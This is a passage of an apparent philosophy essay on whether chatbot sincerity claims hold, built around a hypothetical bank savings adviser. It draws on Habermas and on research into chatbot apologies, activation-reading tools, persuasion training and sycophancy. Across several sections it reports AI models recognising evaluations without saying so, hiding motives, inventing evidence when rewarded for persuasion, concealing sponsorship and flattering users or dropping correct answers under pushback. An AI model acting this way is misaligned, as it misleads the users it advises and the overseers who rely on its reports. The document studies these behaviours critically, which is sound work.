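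An apology requires more than holding a view. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) opened a chat with Microsoft Copilot by complaining that an earlier answer had cost them 130 dollars. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that", that it understood how frustrating this was, and that their trust was important to it. They compare such replies with the philosopher Nick Smith's twelve features of a full apology. These include accepting blame, feeling appropriate emotions and committing to reform, which for Smith means resisting temptations to reoffend over a lifetime. Magnus and colleagues conclude that Copilot does no better than a bank's recorded apology for a delay.

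Smith's list describes an ideal, so falling short of it doesn't prove that chatbots cannot apologise at all. Magnus and colleagues therefore add that an apology requires moral accountability and attitudes about oneself. In their view, a chatbot produces the word "I" because its training text is full of it, and repeating other people's first-person sentences does not give anyone beliefs about themselves. Someone who hears a stranger say "I am angry" learns something about the stranger rather than about themselves.

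Some experiments suggest that models can do more than echo their training text. Researchers add a pattern to a model's internal activity and ask the model about it. According to Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic found that models can sometimes report what the researchers added. The model can't have learned from its training text which pattern the researchers would choose. However, this ability isn't reliable enough for a customer, who can't know whether a given "I think" is a report of this kind or an echo. Detecting an added pattern also doesn't show that a model knows why it recommended an account.

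Magnus and colleagues also consider whether users might play along. The philosopher Fintan Mallory holds that people make believe that chatbots assert things, and that this is useful, just as talk of Orion's belt helps people point out stars even if nobody believes there is a hunter in the sky. Magnus and colleagues accept this for assertion, at least for the sake of argument. But a make-believe apology points to nothing outside the chatbot, so playing along achieves nothing.

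The adviser's sentence contains both kinds of claim. "This account suits you" is about the account and the customer, and she can check it against her plans even if she treats the speaker as a fiction. "I really think" is only about the speaker. If it makes her more confident, that is because she has stopped treating the speaker as a fiction and started to believe the claim.

Magnus and colleagues allow one exception. If a chatbot apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none, its apologies would carry information. Developers could aim for something like this by rewarding a model for admitting that it had broken an instruction when, and only when, it had. Such a confession could be very useful to the bank even if the model felt no remorse, but it would be only as reliable as the checks developers used to decide which confessions to reward.

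### Conduct that researchers can replay

Habermas judges a speaker's sincerity by their conduct. Pütz and Esposito asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, whether 9791 is a prime number. It is, but the chatbot said it was not. When they asked whether it was sure, it apologised and agreed that the number was prime. When they asked again, it apologised and went back to its first answer. A person who behaved like this would have no view on whether 9791 is prime, however sincere each apology sounded.

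That model is old, and current ones are far better at mathematics, but the method is still useful. Researchers can start the same chat with a model a thousand times and change one detail, which nobody could do with a human adviser. If the model recommends the two-year account to a customer with no debts, and still recommends it when the only change is that she owes 6,000 euros at 15 per cent, then her circumstances did not produce the recommendation. If the model switches to another account when the bank's instructions name that one as this month's priority, the recommendation probably came from the instructions.

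The customer sees only one chat, so she can't make these comparisons herself. She also has little to judge the adviser by except its words, since it has no family whose savings it could invest and she won't run into it later outside the chat. She has to rely on other people to run the tests and trust what they report.

### Reading the model instead of watching it

People judge sincerity by conduct partly because they can't observe each other's thoughts. Developers can record everything that happens inside a language model, but the record consists of long lists of numbers called activations.

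Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this is much easier to read. If the adviser's reasoning noted that the customer had no debts and would not need the money for two years, this would support "I really think". But a model may leave out what drove the answer, and this kind of evidence seems to be getting weaker. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

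Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn activations into sentences. The researchers make two more copies of the model they want to study. They train one copy to describe an activation in words, and the other to rebuild the activation from those words alone. The closer the rebuilt list of numbers is to the original, the better the description scores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by

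share explained = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the rebuilt one, *h̄* the average activation, and E the mean over many cases. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this score directly rewards a description for being true or even readable. The researchers get readable text mainly by first training the copies on summaries and then penalising them for drifting too far from that starting point.

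The descriptions nevertheless reveal things that the models do not write. In a test of whether Claude would do damage while writing code, such as deleting important files, 16 per cent of the descriptions showed signs that the model took the situation for a test, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26 per cent on a standard set of programming problems, compared with less than 1 per cent in real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. Nobody can check these figures against what the model "really" believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead rewrote the test scenarios to make them more realistic. The signs of suspicion became rarer, as one would expect if the method were detecting something real.

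They also tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", and the description of its activity at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from the edited description and fed the difference back into the model. At sufficient strength, this made the model replace "rabbit", usually with "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time.

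The result most relevant to judging an adviser comes from a game in which an auditor has to find the hidden motive of a deliberately corrupted model. The model has dozens of oddities that share a single cause, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. Without access to the training data, auditors found the cause in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when they could read the descriptions, and in less than 3 per cent with other tools. The method therefore helps a good deal but still usually fails. The descriptions also contain inventions, such as a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes rather than trusting single statements, and tries to confirm them by other means. Lindsey writes that the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect activations directly.

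Suppose the tools improve, and an auditor reads the adviser's activations just before "I really think this account suits you" and finds "customer is nervous, mention the guarantee, avoid the withdrawal penalty". If other methods confirmed this, it would be hard to defend the sentence as sincere. A reading such as "fits her plans" would be less conclusive, because the model might register that the account fits and still recommend it for another reason. To test this, the auditor would have to alter that part of the activity, as with the rabbit, and see whether the recommendation changed.

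Even a perfect reading would not redeem the claim in Habermas's sense, because the speaker has to redeem it. A woman who suspects that her husband was not at the office can check his phone's location. She may find that he told her the truth, but he has done nothing to earn her trust. A reading also covers only a moment, while sincerity affects what the speaker does later. Someone who really thinks an account suits a friend will tell the friend if the terms get worse next month.

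Inspection could still help redeem a sincerity claim if the bank did the redeeming. The bank could hire an independent auditor, publish the findings and retrain the adviser if the readings were bad. Customers could judge these actions as they judge other conduct. But the bank would have to avoid training the adviser on the readings themselves until they looked sincere, because the readings would then be no better evidence of sincerity than the adviser's own assurances.

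### Can the bank vouch for what its adviser thinks?

On the proxy view, the people behind a machine vouch for what it says. Williams and Bayne trace the idea to Philip Nickel, Spahn's co-author, who in 2013 compared the machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to the shop for flour. Her father is responsible for the request, even though she is the one who speaks. Nickel adds that some artificial speech may have no one responsible for it. Green and Michel apply the idea to a police department that implicitly endorses the traffic fines its AI system issues.

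Williams and Bayne raise two objections. The first is that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no one in the father's position, because no person directly helped produce its sentences. This objection is weak in the case of the savings adviser, because the bank introduced it to customers as their adviser.

The other objection, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn, is more troublesome. Some proxies only pass on a message, like a secretary reading from a script. Others, like a press officer, decide what to say on someone's behalf and make their own claims about what that person thinks. The adviser fits neither description well. Nobody at the bank wrote the sentence, so there was no message to pass on. If the adviser is like a press officer, it has to make claims of its own, which brings back all the doubts about whether a model can assert anything.

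The bank can solve this problem for claims to truth and rightness. It can promise to honour any rate the adviser quotes, as a shop honours a price label printed by mistake, and it can accept complaints about what the adviser should have asked. A sincerity claim is harder for the bank to take over. When a press officer says that the minister is sorry, the statement is sincere only if the minister is sorry. Nobody at the bank has heard of this customer, so nobody there thinks that the account suits her.

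However, the bank can vouch for something close to sincerity. It can guarantee that the recommendation was based on an assessment of the customer's circumstances and would have changed if those circumstances had been different. This is roughly what she wanted to know when she wondered whether the adviser meant it. The bank can make good on that guarantee over time, for instance by waiving the withdrawal penalty when the adviser failed to ask about debts. The bank also meets Butlin and Viebahn's last condition, because it would lose customers if it lost its credibility.

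### "I really think this account suits you"

The developers rewarded version A for accurate answers. The customer said she has no debts and won't need the money for two years, and the recommendation depends on both facts. Whether the model itself raises a sincerity claim is still in dispute. It may have a state that deserves to be called a view, though saying it "really" thinks probably overstates the case. If the advice turns out badly, the bank can answer for it. The recommendation would be more accurate as "Given what you've told me, this account suits you", and the customer would lose nothing by the change.

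In version B, the bank presents the same sentence as advice but had the developers reward the model for sign-ups. The model may contain an accurate representation of her needs that played no part in the recommendation. It may even represent the account as a poor fit and generate the sentence anyway, which would come as close to lying as a system without intentions can. Or it may not represent whether the account suits her at all. These differences would matter to an auditor, but the bank can't vouch for the sentence in any of these cases, because it never arranged for her needs to decide the advice. If the bank knows this and lets her rely on the sentence, it is insincere even if the model is incapable of sincerity.

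Suppose the account does suit her and the model, in whatever sense it can, thinks so. That would not show that version B is free of manipulation. Stone and Stojnić make a similar point about Guinzburg's essays. If a future ChatGPT had real taste and found her work stunning, they argue, its gushing would still be manipulative, because it leads users to overrate the tool and use it compulsively. S was also sincere when he asked H to give Y the money. He wanted her to do it, and his conduct would have confirmed this however long she watched.

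## Does training for an effect settle what a conversation aims at?

S meant his request, but H's complaint is about what he was after when he made it. To complain about version B in the same way, the customer would have to say what the savings adviser was after. Sign-ups are the obvious answer, since the developers rewarded them. But people could mean four different things by the aim of a chat with the adviser:

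- The reward: what the developers scored during training, here whether the customer signed up.
- The disposition: how the trained model tends to reply across many chats.
- The instruction: what the bank tells the model to do.
- The guide: whatever in this chat led the model to generate this reply and not another.

The effect a model is trained for can differ from the aim of a particular conversation. The bank could instruct a model trained for accuracy to sell accounts. Training for sign-ups could leave version B with a habit of praising the bank's app, even to a customer who only wants to close her account. If she asks what 3 per cent of 8,000 euros is, the answer "240 euros" probably depends only on the arithmetic.

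A persuasive reply doesn't show that anyone trained the model to persuade. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* lists three possible sources of such replies: examples in the pretraining text, rewards during tuning, and instructions in the conversation.

### How a reward changes the odds

Developers who tune a model by reward (reinforcement learning) usually also penalise it for drifting too far from the original model, because otherwise it may end up generating strange text that happens to score well. In the standard version, training looks for the probabilities *p* that maximise

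average reward − β × KL(*p*, *p*₀)

Here *p*₀ stands for the original model's probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(*p*/*p*₀) over the tuned model's replies, and it is zero if nothing has changed. β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the original model.

At the best *p*, moving a sliver of probability from one reply to another gains nothing. For that to hold, reward − β log(*p*/*p*₀) must be the same for every reply, which gives

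*p*(reply) = *p*₀(reply) × exp(reward / β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that researchers tuning language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the original probabilities as a prior belief about what to say, which the reward then updates like evidence.

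Suppose the savings adviser can give only two replies. The balanced reply states the interest rate and the withdrawal penalty and suggests comparing other banks. The pressing reply tells the customer that the account is perfect for her and that she should lock in the rate today. The reward is the share of customers who sign up, and β is 0.1.

| Reply | Original probability | Sign-up rate | exp(rate / 0.1) | Probability × exp | Tuned probability |
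|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 17% |
| Pressing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 148.4 | 29.7 | 83% |

The pressing reply rises from 20 to about 83 per cent of chats, and overall sign-ups rise from 26 to 45 per cent. With β at 1, the pressing reply would have reached only 25 per cent of chats, so the result depends on both what the developers reward and how much drift they allow.

No step in this calculation represents an intention to deceive. It uses two numbers for each reply, and both would be the same whether or not the rate was about to fall. Suppose the pressing reply takes two forms that win customers equally often. Nine times in ten it explains a real advantage of acting today, and one time in ten it invents a deadline. Training multiplies the frequency of both forms by the same factor, so the honest form stays nine times as common, but the invented deadline still rises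 from 2 per cent of all chats to about 8 per cent.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that common training methods such as PPO and GRPO only approximate this objective. Training also changes habits that carry over from one question to another, so the 83 per cent figure indicates the direction of the change and is not a forecast.

### Selected for sign-ups

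After tuning, the pressing reply is common because it led to sign-ups. If the balanced reply had led to more, it would be common instead. Biologists explain in much the same way why a heart has the function of pumping blood, although a heart has no intentions. One can argue that version B's replies likewise have a strategic function, since tuning selected them for what they get customers to do.

This argument is more demanding than the claim that structure suffices for strategic action, because it requires a history of selection. Developers can check that history in their training records without settling whether the model has intentions. The history also gives the customer something definite to object to. The adviser told her to hurry because hurrying people had led to sign-ups, not because of her own plans.

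But a disposition's function depends on where the disposition came from, which may be a poor guide to what a speaker is now doing. Hospitals pay their doctors, but nobody concludes that a doctor who asks about a cough is aiming at her salary. A defender of strategic functions can reply that a salary rewards someone who already has aims of her own, whereas tuning forms the model's dispositions in the first place. That is a real difference, but rewards helped form the doctor's dispositions too. Her medical school passed students who gave the right diagnosis and failed those who didn't, but she isn't trying to pass an exam when she treats a patient now.

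A learner can also pick up a goal that differs from what earned the reward. Evolution favoured a taste for sweet things because sweet food contained energy, yet people also enjoy diet cola, which contains almost none. AI researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a model learns a goal that matched the reward in training but differs from it in other situations. Version B, for example, might have learned to reassure people. It would then reassure a customer who says she is relieved to have decided against the account, even though the bank gains nothing from it.

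I expect a bank's main objection would be that some rewards can be earned only by giving good reasons.

 

Suppose all the bank's customers were auditors who check every claim, ask about penalties and sign only if the account is the best one for them. Rewarding sign-ups would then favour replies that give correct and relevant reasons. If the account didn't suit an auditor, no reply would win a sign-up, so training would, according to the formula, leave the original model's habits unchanged. The auditors it did suit would still sign if they learned about the training, so the bank would not be relying on a mistake.

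This makes the question partly empirical, because whether training for an effect produces an honest persuader depends on which replies have that effect on the people, or the simulated people, who supply the reward.

### What models learn from persuading

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, give the most favourable picture. They start from Bayesian persuasion, a theory by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in which a sender influences a rational receiver only by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose the two-year account suits 30 customers in 100, and a customer signs up if she thinks there is at least an even chance that it suits her. An adviser who recommends it only to those 30 gets 30 sign-ups. If he also recommends it to 30 of the other 70, there is exactly an even chance that it suits any customer who gets the recommendation,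 so all 60 sign up. In the theory, the adviser has to commit to this rule publicly, so the customer knows he follows it and his aim of getting sign-ups isn't concealed.

Cheng and You trained a small Llama model to change another model's stance on a seven-point scale, and rewarded it for the increase in support. They set the penalty for drift very low, at 0.001. Over three rounds of conversation, the average gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points, and the trained model became better at persuading models that were not used in its training. Across the models they studied, the most common strategies were offering evidence, appealing to credibility and stressing the impact of a decision.

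That sounds much like honest argument, but the training left out the public commitment that makes persuasion open in the theory. The listening model received the message but not the rule behind it. Classifying a message as "evidence" also doesn't show that the evidence was real.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, gave their models a fixed list of evidence for each case, so they could check the models' claims against it. The cases were trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model played the prosecutor and another the juror, and the prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's probability of conviction. For a stubborn juror who started at 10 per cent, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points in the smaller of the two main models.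 Invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. In the case of Francis Smith, tried for murder in 1804 after a ghost scare in Hammersmith, a model claimed, without support from the evidence, that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

In 8,800 simulated trials, misrepresentation, invented evidence and logical argument all went with larger shifts in belief, so the reward didn't favour dishonesty as such. This is expected, since the formula raises the probability of whatever works.

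Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether their invented claims were true. Models accepted more of these claims the longer they had trained, and more when they were still playing the prosecutor. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because models that the researchers trained to spot fabrications almost perfectly used about as many misleading or coercive strategies as before.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a reward tied even more closely to the listener. After each turn, the method probes the probabilities inside the listening model to measure how the simulated listener's beliefs have changed. The persuader can be rewarded for changing those beliefs even if the listener has not yet voiced any agreement.

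Simulated listeners may be easier to fool than people, or may be fooled by different things. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models on the preferences of simulated customers, voters and social media users, and showed people some of the sales pitches. People preferred the trained model's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. Misrepresentation, disinformation and other harmful content increased in nine cases out of ten, often from a low level. For example, the share of one model's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent under one training method.

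The exceptions in El and Zou's results matter more for this question. When rewarded for approval, that same model misrepresented products more often, even though its pitches won hardly any more customers. The other model's social media posts became more popular under the same kind of reward, while the share containing disinformation fell, from 7.8 per cent to 5.5 per cent under one method.

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with models instructed to persuade them. In some conditions, a second model predicted how much each of at least 12 candidate replies would change the person's mind, and the system sent the reply with the largest predicted effect. For two open Llama models, this made the chats 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and lowered the share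 of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

Lying doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. The amount of checkable information in a chat accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between conditions. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean towards treating the inaccuracies as a by-product of supplying so much information. If so, selection made false claims more common without giving them a function, much as the heart makes a thumping noise that doesn't help it pump blood.

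Their method also shows why it matters which aim one is talking about. Choosing among candidate replies did not alter the model that wrote them, so the model gained no new disposition. But the system chose every reply the user read by predicting how much it would change her mind. The Zurich researchers chose their comments for r/changemyview in a similar way. In systems like these, the intended effect directly guides each reply, even if the model is no more inclined to persuade than before.

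### Aims that come from an instruction

A deployer can get a strong effect without persuasion training. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and let people choose a book with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent of participants chose one. When the researchers instructed it to steer people towards those books, 61.2 per cent chose one. The effect did not differ significantly between the five models they used.

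So a conversation isn't communicative just because the model was trained without a persuasive reward. But the instruction doesn't settle what the conversation aims at either, because models respond differently to the same instruction. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, asked 23 models to help customers book flights and to favour certain airlines, whose tickets cost nearly twice as much. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive flight 83 per cent of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28 per cent. When told to consider only the customer's interests, many models recommended it less often, but GPT-5.1 generally recommended it more often.

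The customer's own words can also change the result. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated these experiments with twelve models and found that a user request of about thirty tokens removed the bias towards sponsored products in all of them. This remedy did not apply to harmful products. A bias that a short request can remove looks more like a response to the text of the chat than a settled goal.

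### Would the adviser mention the withdrawal penalty?

A better test of what guides a system is whether it still discloses a relevant fact when doing so lowers its score. For version B, the fact could be the penalty for early withdrawal. Testers would need some chats in which mentioning the penalty reduces sign-ups and others in which it doesn't, because an adviser that never mentions it may lack the information. If version B mentions the penalty only when this doesn't reduce sign-ups, its replies depend on sign-ups, but if it mentions the penalty in both kinds of chat, they depend on what the customer needs to know. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* similarly reserves the term "strategic deception" for systems that deceive selectively, depending on incentives or instructions.

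The formula predicts how often a model trained for sign-ups would mention the penalty. Suppose the original model mentions it in 90 per cent of chats and β is again 0.1. If mentioning the penalty lowers the sign-up rate by 10 percentage points, the tuned model will mention it in 77 per cent of chats, and if it lowers the rate by 30 points, in 31 per cent. An adviser guided by the customer's needs would mention it in about 90 per cent of chats in both cases.

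Testers should also try situations that did not come up in training. For example, a customer could mention that she once lost money by tying it up and has hated doing so ever since. If the adviser then stops mentioning the penalty, it is doing more than repeating phrases that worked before, and it is much harder to deny that it has something like a goal.

The same test applies to people. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation passes it if she tells a patient that physiotherapy would do just as well. Her pay gives her a reason to keep quiet, but it doesn't guide what she says.

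The fact must be one that the hearer can expect a sincere speaker to reveal. A barrister who leaves it to the other side to raise the weak points of her case is acting strategically, but everyone in court knows her role. A speaker who fails the test is therefore acting strategically, but is concealing it only if the hearer takes the speaker for an impartial adviser.

Disclosure also has to lower the model's total score. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misleading or coercive strategy that an auditing model found. This cut the use of such strategies by more than half, but it also made the gains in persuasion much smaller. A model trained this way may avoid fabrication only because it loses points for it. To find out, testers would have to use a fact whose omission the auditor doesn't penalise.

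Wu and colleagues come closest to this test. When models brought up a sponsored flight that the customer hadn't asked about, they concealed the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average and the price 21 per cent of the time, although the researchers detected no false statements about the flights. Claude 4.5 Opus almost always concealed the sponsorship but never the price, so a model can pass the test for one fact and fail it for another. However, these models were following an instruction and had no score to lose, and the researchers did not vary the consequences of disclosure. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tests for a similar bias without any instruction, by asking models about controversies involving the companies that made them. Only some companies' models played down the controversies, and it is unclear whether anyone had rewarded them for doing so.

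In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained models to haggle over groceries and rewarded them for their share of the gain from the trade. Another model rated how honest each was about its own price limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being fully helpful even against its own interest. Training the seller lowered its honesty rating by up to 0.72 points, although nobody rewarded deception and a penalty discouraged the model from drifting from its original behaviour. But a shopkeeper who won't reveal his lowest price is still openly acting as a seller. The result would count for more if the seller had posed as the buyer's adviser.

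Two other studies examine whether honesty lowers the score. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), researchers altered a sales agent's internal activity to make it more honest about a product with known flaws, and it generally sold less. But *AI-LieDar* (2024) describes an agent that had to get tenants to renew their leases in a building with noisy renovations ahead. It told a noise-sensitive tenant about the work, offered a discount and flexible terms, and got the renewal. The agent was honest, but it didn't pass the test, because honesty didn't lower its score.

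None of these studies combines a known training reward, real customers and a disclosure that deters customers more in some chats than in others. The bank could run such a study with version B, since it already records the chats and the sign-ups. Suppose it found that the adviser mentions the penalty in 90 per cent of chats where this doesn't put customers off, but in 31 per cent of those where it does. The managers could then no longer say that they had only rewarded sign-ups and didn't know how the adviser was getting them.

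## Deception that the speaker is unaware of

Without such figures, the managers might sincerely believe that their adviser only helps people. They would then not be manipulating customers in Habermas's sense, but the adviser's conversations with customers might still be systematically distorted communication, in which the speaker is deceived too. Habermas developed this concept with neurotic patients and unhappy families in mind. It may also fit language models that have learned to agree with people, though it is harder to say what a model would be unaware of.

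### A family that never disagrees

In *On systematically distorted communication* (1970), Habermas argued that a theory of communicative competence should start from the disturbances that psychoanalysts deal with, rather than from a native speaker's knowledge of her language. To understand things patients say and do that make no sense at first, analysts need a theory of how these came about. Habermas had already taken one from Freud in *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968), which Gross quotes. In this theory, a child in conflict with someone more powerful stops putting one of his motives into words. As an adult he still speaks grammatically, but part of what he means has become private, and he can't explain it because he doesn't understand it himself.

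A 1974 essay extends this idea to families. Suppose a couple run a bakery and assume that their son will take it over, but he would rather be a nurse. All three believe that the family agrees about everything important, so none of them can admit to the conflict, and it persists. When the son mentions that he has ordered a nursing prospectus, his mother says, "Good, first aid is always useful in a kitchen," and his father changes the subject. Afterwards, all three would sincerely say that they had discussed his plans and that nobody had objected.

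Habermas calls this a pseudo-consensus. The translator's introduction to Habermas (2001) lists some ways families protect one. They break off the conversation, restate a disagreement as an agreement, or falsely return each other's gestures. In extreme cases, they behave so inconsistently that they stop making sense.

When the mother says "Good", she makes a sincerity claim that she can't redeem, because she isn't pleased. Normally somebody would challenge her, but here everyone carries on as if the claim were in order, which makes the family appear to agree. Habermas finds this paradoxical, since the violated claims themselves "serve to keep up the appearance of consensual action". The result isn't always peaceful. In another of his cases, which Gross summarises, an upset person mistakes a relative's calm for indifference and gets angry, and the relative gets angry in return.

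The mother would be manipulating her son if she knew she was steering him away from nursing. If she had never heard the word "prospectus", she would merely have misunderstood him. If she said, "Go, and we'll stop paying your rent," she would be openly switching to strategy. According to the translator's introduction, communicative action stops when people lack the language or turn to strategy, whereas in systematically distorted communication it continues although its conditions no longer hold. Austin called it a "misfire" when a speech act fails outright, as when someone with no authority to marry people pronounces a couple married. The mother's reply doesn't misfire, but it doesn't succeed in the ordinary way either.

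Habermas's 1981 summary (p. 169) is narrower than the 1974 essay. In the summary, the speaker deceives herself about being oriented towards success. The earlier essay also covers someone who breaks a social norm while thinking he is following it, or who talks unintelligibly without noticing. These speakers need not be trying to get anything from anyone. The mother fits both versions, but a language model might fit only the earlier one.

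### Who may say that others deceive themselves?

The theory predicts that the mother will deny blocking her son's plans, so it is unclear what could count against the diagnosis, or who is entitled to make it. The difficulty grows when critics diagnose whole societies. *Psychoanalysis and the Methodology of Critique* describes the analogy behind this practice, in which the critic is to society what the analyst is to a patient.

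Keane (1984), in *Elements of a Radical Theory of Public Life*, calls the analogy with psychoanalysis inappropriate for politics. Gross reports that Thomas McCarthy, Habermas's friend and translator, argued the same in detail. Patients come to an analyst because they are suffering. They resist what they learn about themselves, work through this resistance over years and project childhood fears and wishes onto the analyst. McCarthy finds no precise equivalent of any of this in politics. Gross replies that societies need something roughly similar, including a transfer of hopes and fears to leaders who have authority without being authoritarian. Because this reply still relies on authority, it does little to address worries about the authority of the critic.

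Gross has a better reply. An analyst doesn't need a superior kind of reason, because she can appeal to standards that the patient already accepts, such as consistency. His example comes from Victor Klemperer, a scholar of Jewish descent who escaped from Dresden near the end of the Second World War. On the way he met a pharmacist who resented Hitler's arrogance towards other nations, since she had a Lithuanian grandmother and saw no reason why Lithuanians should be worth less than Germans. When Klemperer suggested that the same might apply to Jews, she said that Jews were a somewhat different case, though she had never known any. Anyone could see the inconsistency without a theory of the unconscious. But pointing it out didn't change her mind, and Gross concedes that critics also need emotional appeals and, beyond these, institutional changes.

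Sometimes a diagnosis can rest on records. Gross cites a study in which doctors prescribed more of a drug company's products after going on trips to sunny resorts at its expense. Most were unaware of the change and denied that such enticements affected them. In another study, 84 per cent of hospital residents thought that gifts from the industry influenced other doctors, while 82 per cent thought they were unaffected themselves. In the first study, one can compare what the doctors prescribed with what they believed about it, without having to interpret their childhoods.

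Gross explains the doctors' blindness with research by Jason Dana and George Loewenstein, who found that self-interest changes which information people look for and how they weigh it, even after someone has warned them about the bias. This accounts for the self-deception without a repressed childhood conflict. Some philosophers would object that it leaves out too much. *The Isolation of the Unconscious in Habermas's Thought* argues that Habermas already limits the unconscious too severely, and that speech acts in general have an unconscious side as well as a conscious one. Rech and Silveira (2024), in *Driven Again?*, contrast Habermas's use of psychoanalysis with that of the philosopher Amy Allen, so critical theorists have not settled the question. For doctors and drug companies, though, the simpler explanation seems sufficient.

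Critics also accuse Habermas of abandoning the subject, a complaint Keane made in 1984 and Gross later repeated. In Keane's view, Habermas came to analyse communication as if all participants were already competent and wanted to agree, which ignores how people talk under unequal power. The translator's introduction defends Habermas's idealised model on the grounds that a doctor needs some idea of health to recognise an illness. That justifies describing undistorted communication first, but not leaving out distorted communication afterwards. Psychoanalysis may have continued to influence Habermas after he lost interest in the topic. Ipperciel (1998), in *L’idée de pathologie de la société chez Habermas*, argues that it still shaped the 1981 book, although Habermas had explicitly rejected it as a model for social criticism. Gross also claims that other scholars have neglected distorted communication,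 but this is doubtful, since Susen (2009), in *Between Emancipation and Domination*, describes an extensive debate about it.

### Agreement that users reward

The bank rewarded its adviser for answers that customers found helpful, and the adviser came to reassure them too much. AI researchers call this kind of behaviour sycophancy. A sycophantic model agrees with users, flatters them or gives up a correct answer when they object.

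In a well-known case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

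OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had approved of flattery, although nobody had asked for it. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the new reward weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Researchers disagree about how much of the behaviour comes from such rewards. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) review the debate in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Researchers usually attribute sycophancy to training on human approval, but Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large models already agreed with users' stated opinions after pretraining, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency.

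Part of the disagreement is about measurement, because most studies count how often a model changes its answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 80 per cent and a particular wrong answer 10 per cent. Yao and colleagues measure the right answer's lead by the logarithm of the ratio:

lead = log(0.8 / 0.1) ≈ 2.1

If the user says "I think it's B" and the probabilities become 50 and 40 per cent, the lead falls to log(0.5 / 0.4) ≈ 0.2. Nine-tenths of the lead is gone, but a count of changed answers would show no effect. If the model had started at 60 and 30 per cent, a lead of 0.7, a drop of the same size would have changed its answer. A model may therefore seem less sycophantic than another only because it started out more confident.

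Yao and colleagues applied this measure to 13 versions of open models with seven or eight billion parameters, some only pretrained and others trained further. They found two tendencies with different origins. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the question, and deferred more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. This could be a sensible tendency to learn from human writing, where professors are more often right about their subjects.

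The other habit was giving in when a user objected during a conversation. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every later version dropped correct answers more often. If the objection named an alternative, most of the later models gave up answers they had held firmly almost as often as those they had held loosely. Someone weighing the objection as evidence would give up a firmly held answer less readily than a loosely held one.

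These results complicate the idea that models agree with users because users reward it. Some of the later versions had learned only by imitating example answers and had not yet been trained on preferences. They gave in too, perhaps because the examples came from people or models with the same habit.

### What users say they want

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, with different instructions. One version had no special instructions. The "objective" version was told to judge users' claims on their merits and hold its position unless users gave it a good reason to change. The "hard-sycophantic" version was told to put agreement before accuracy.

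| Version of GPT-5.4-mini | Agrees with the user's view on questions about language research | Accuracy on factual questions after repeated objections |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
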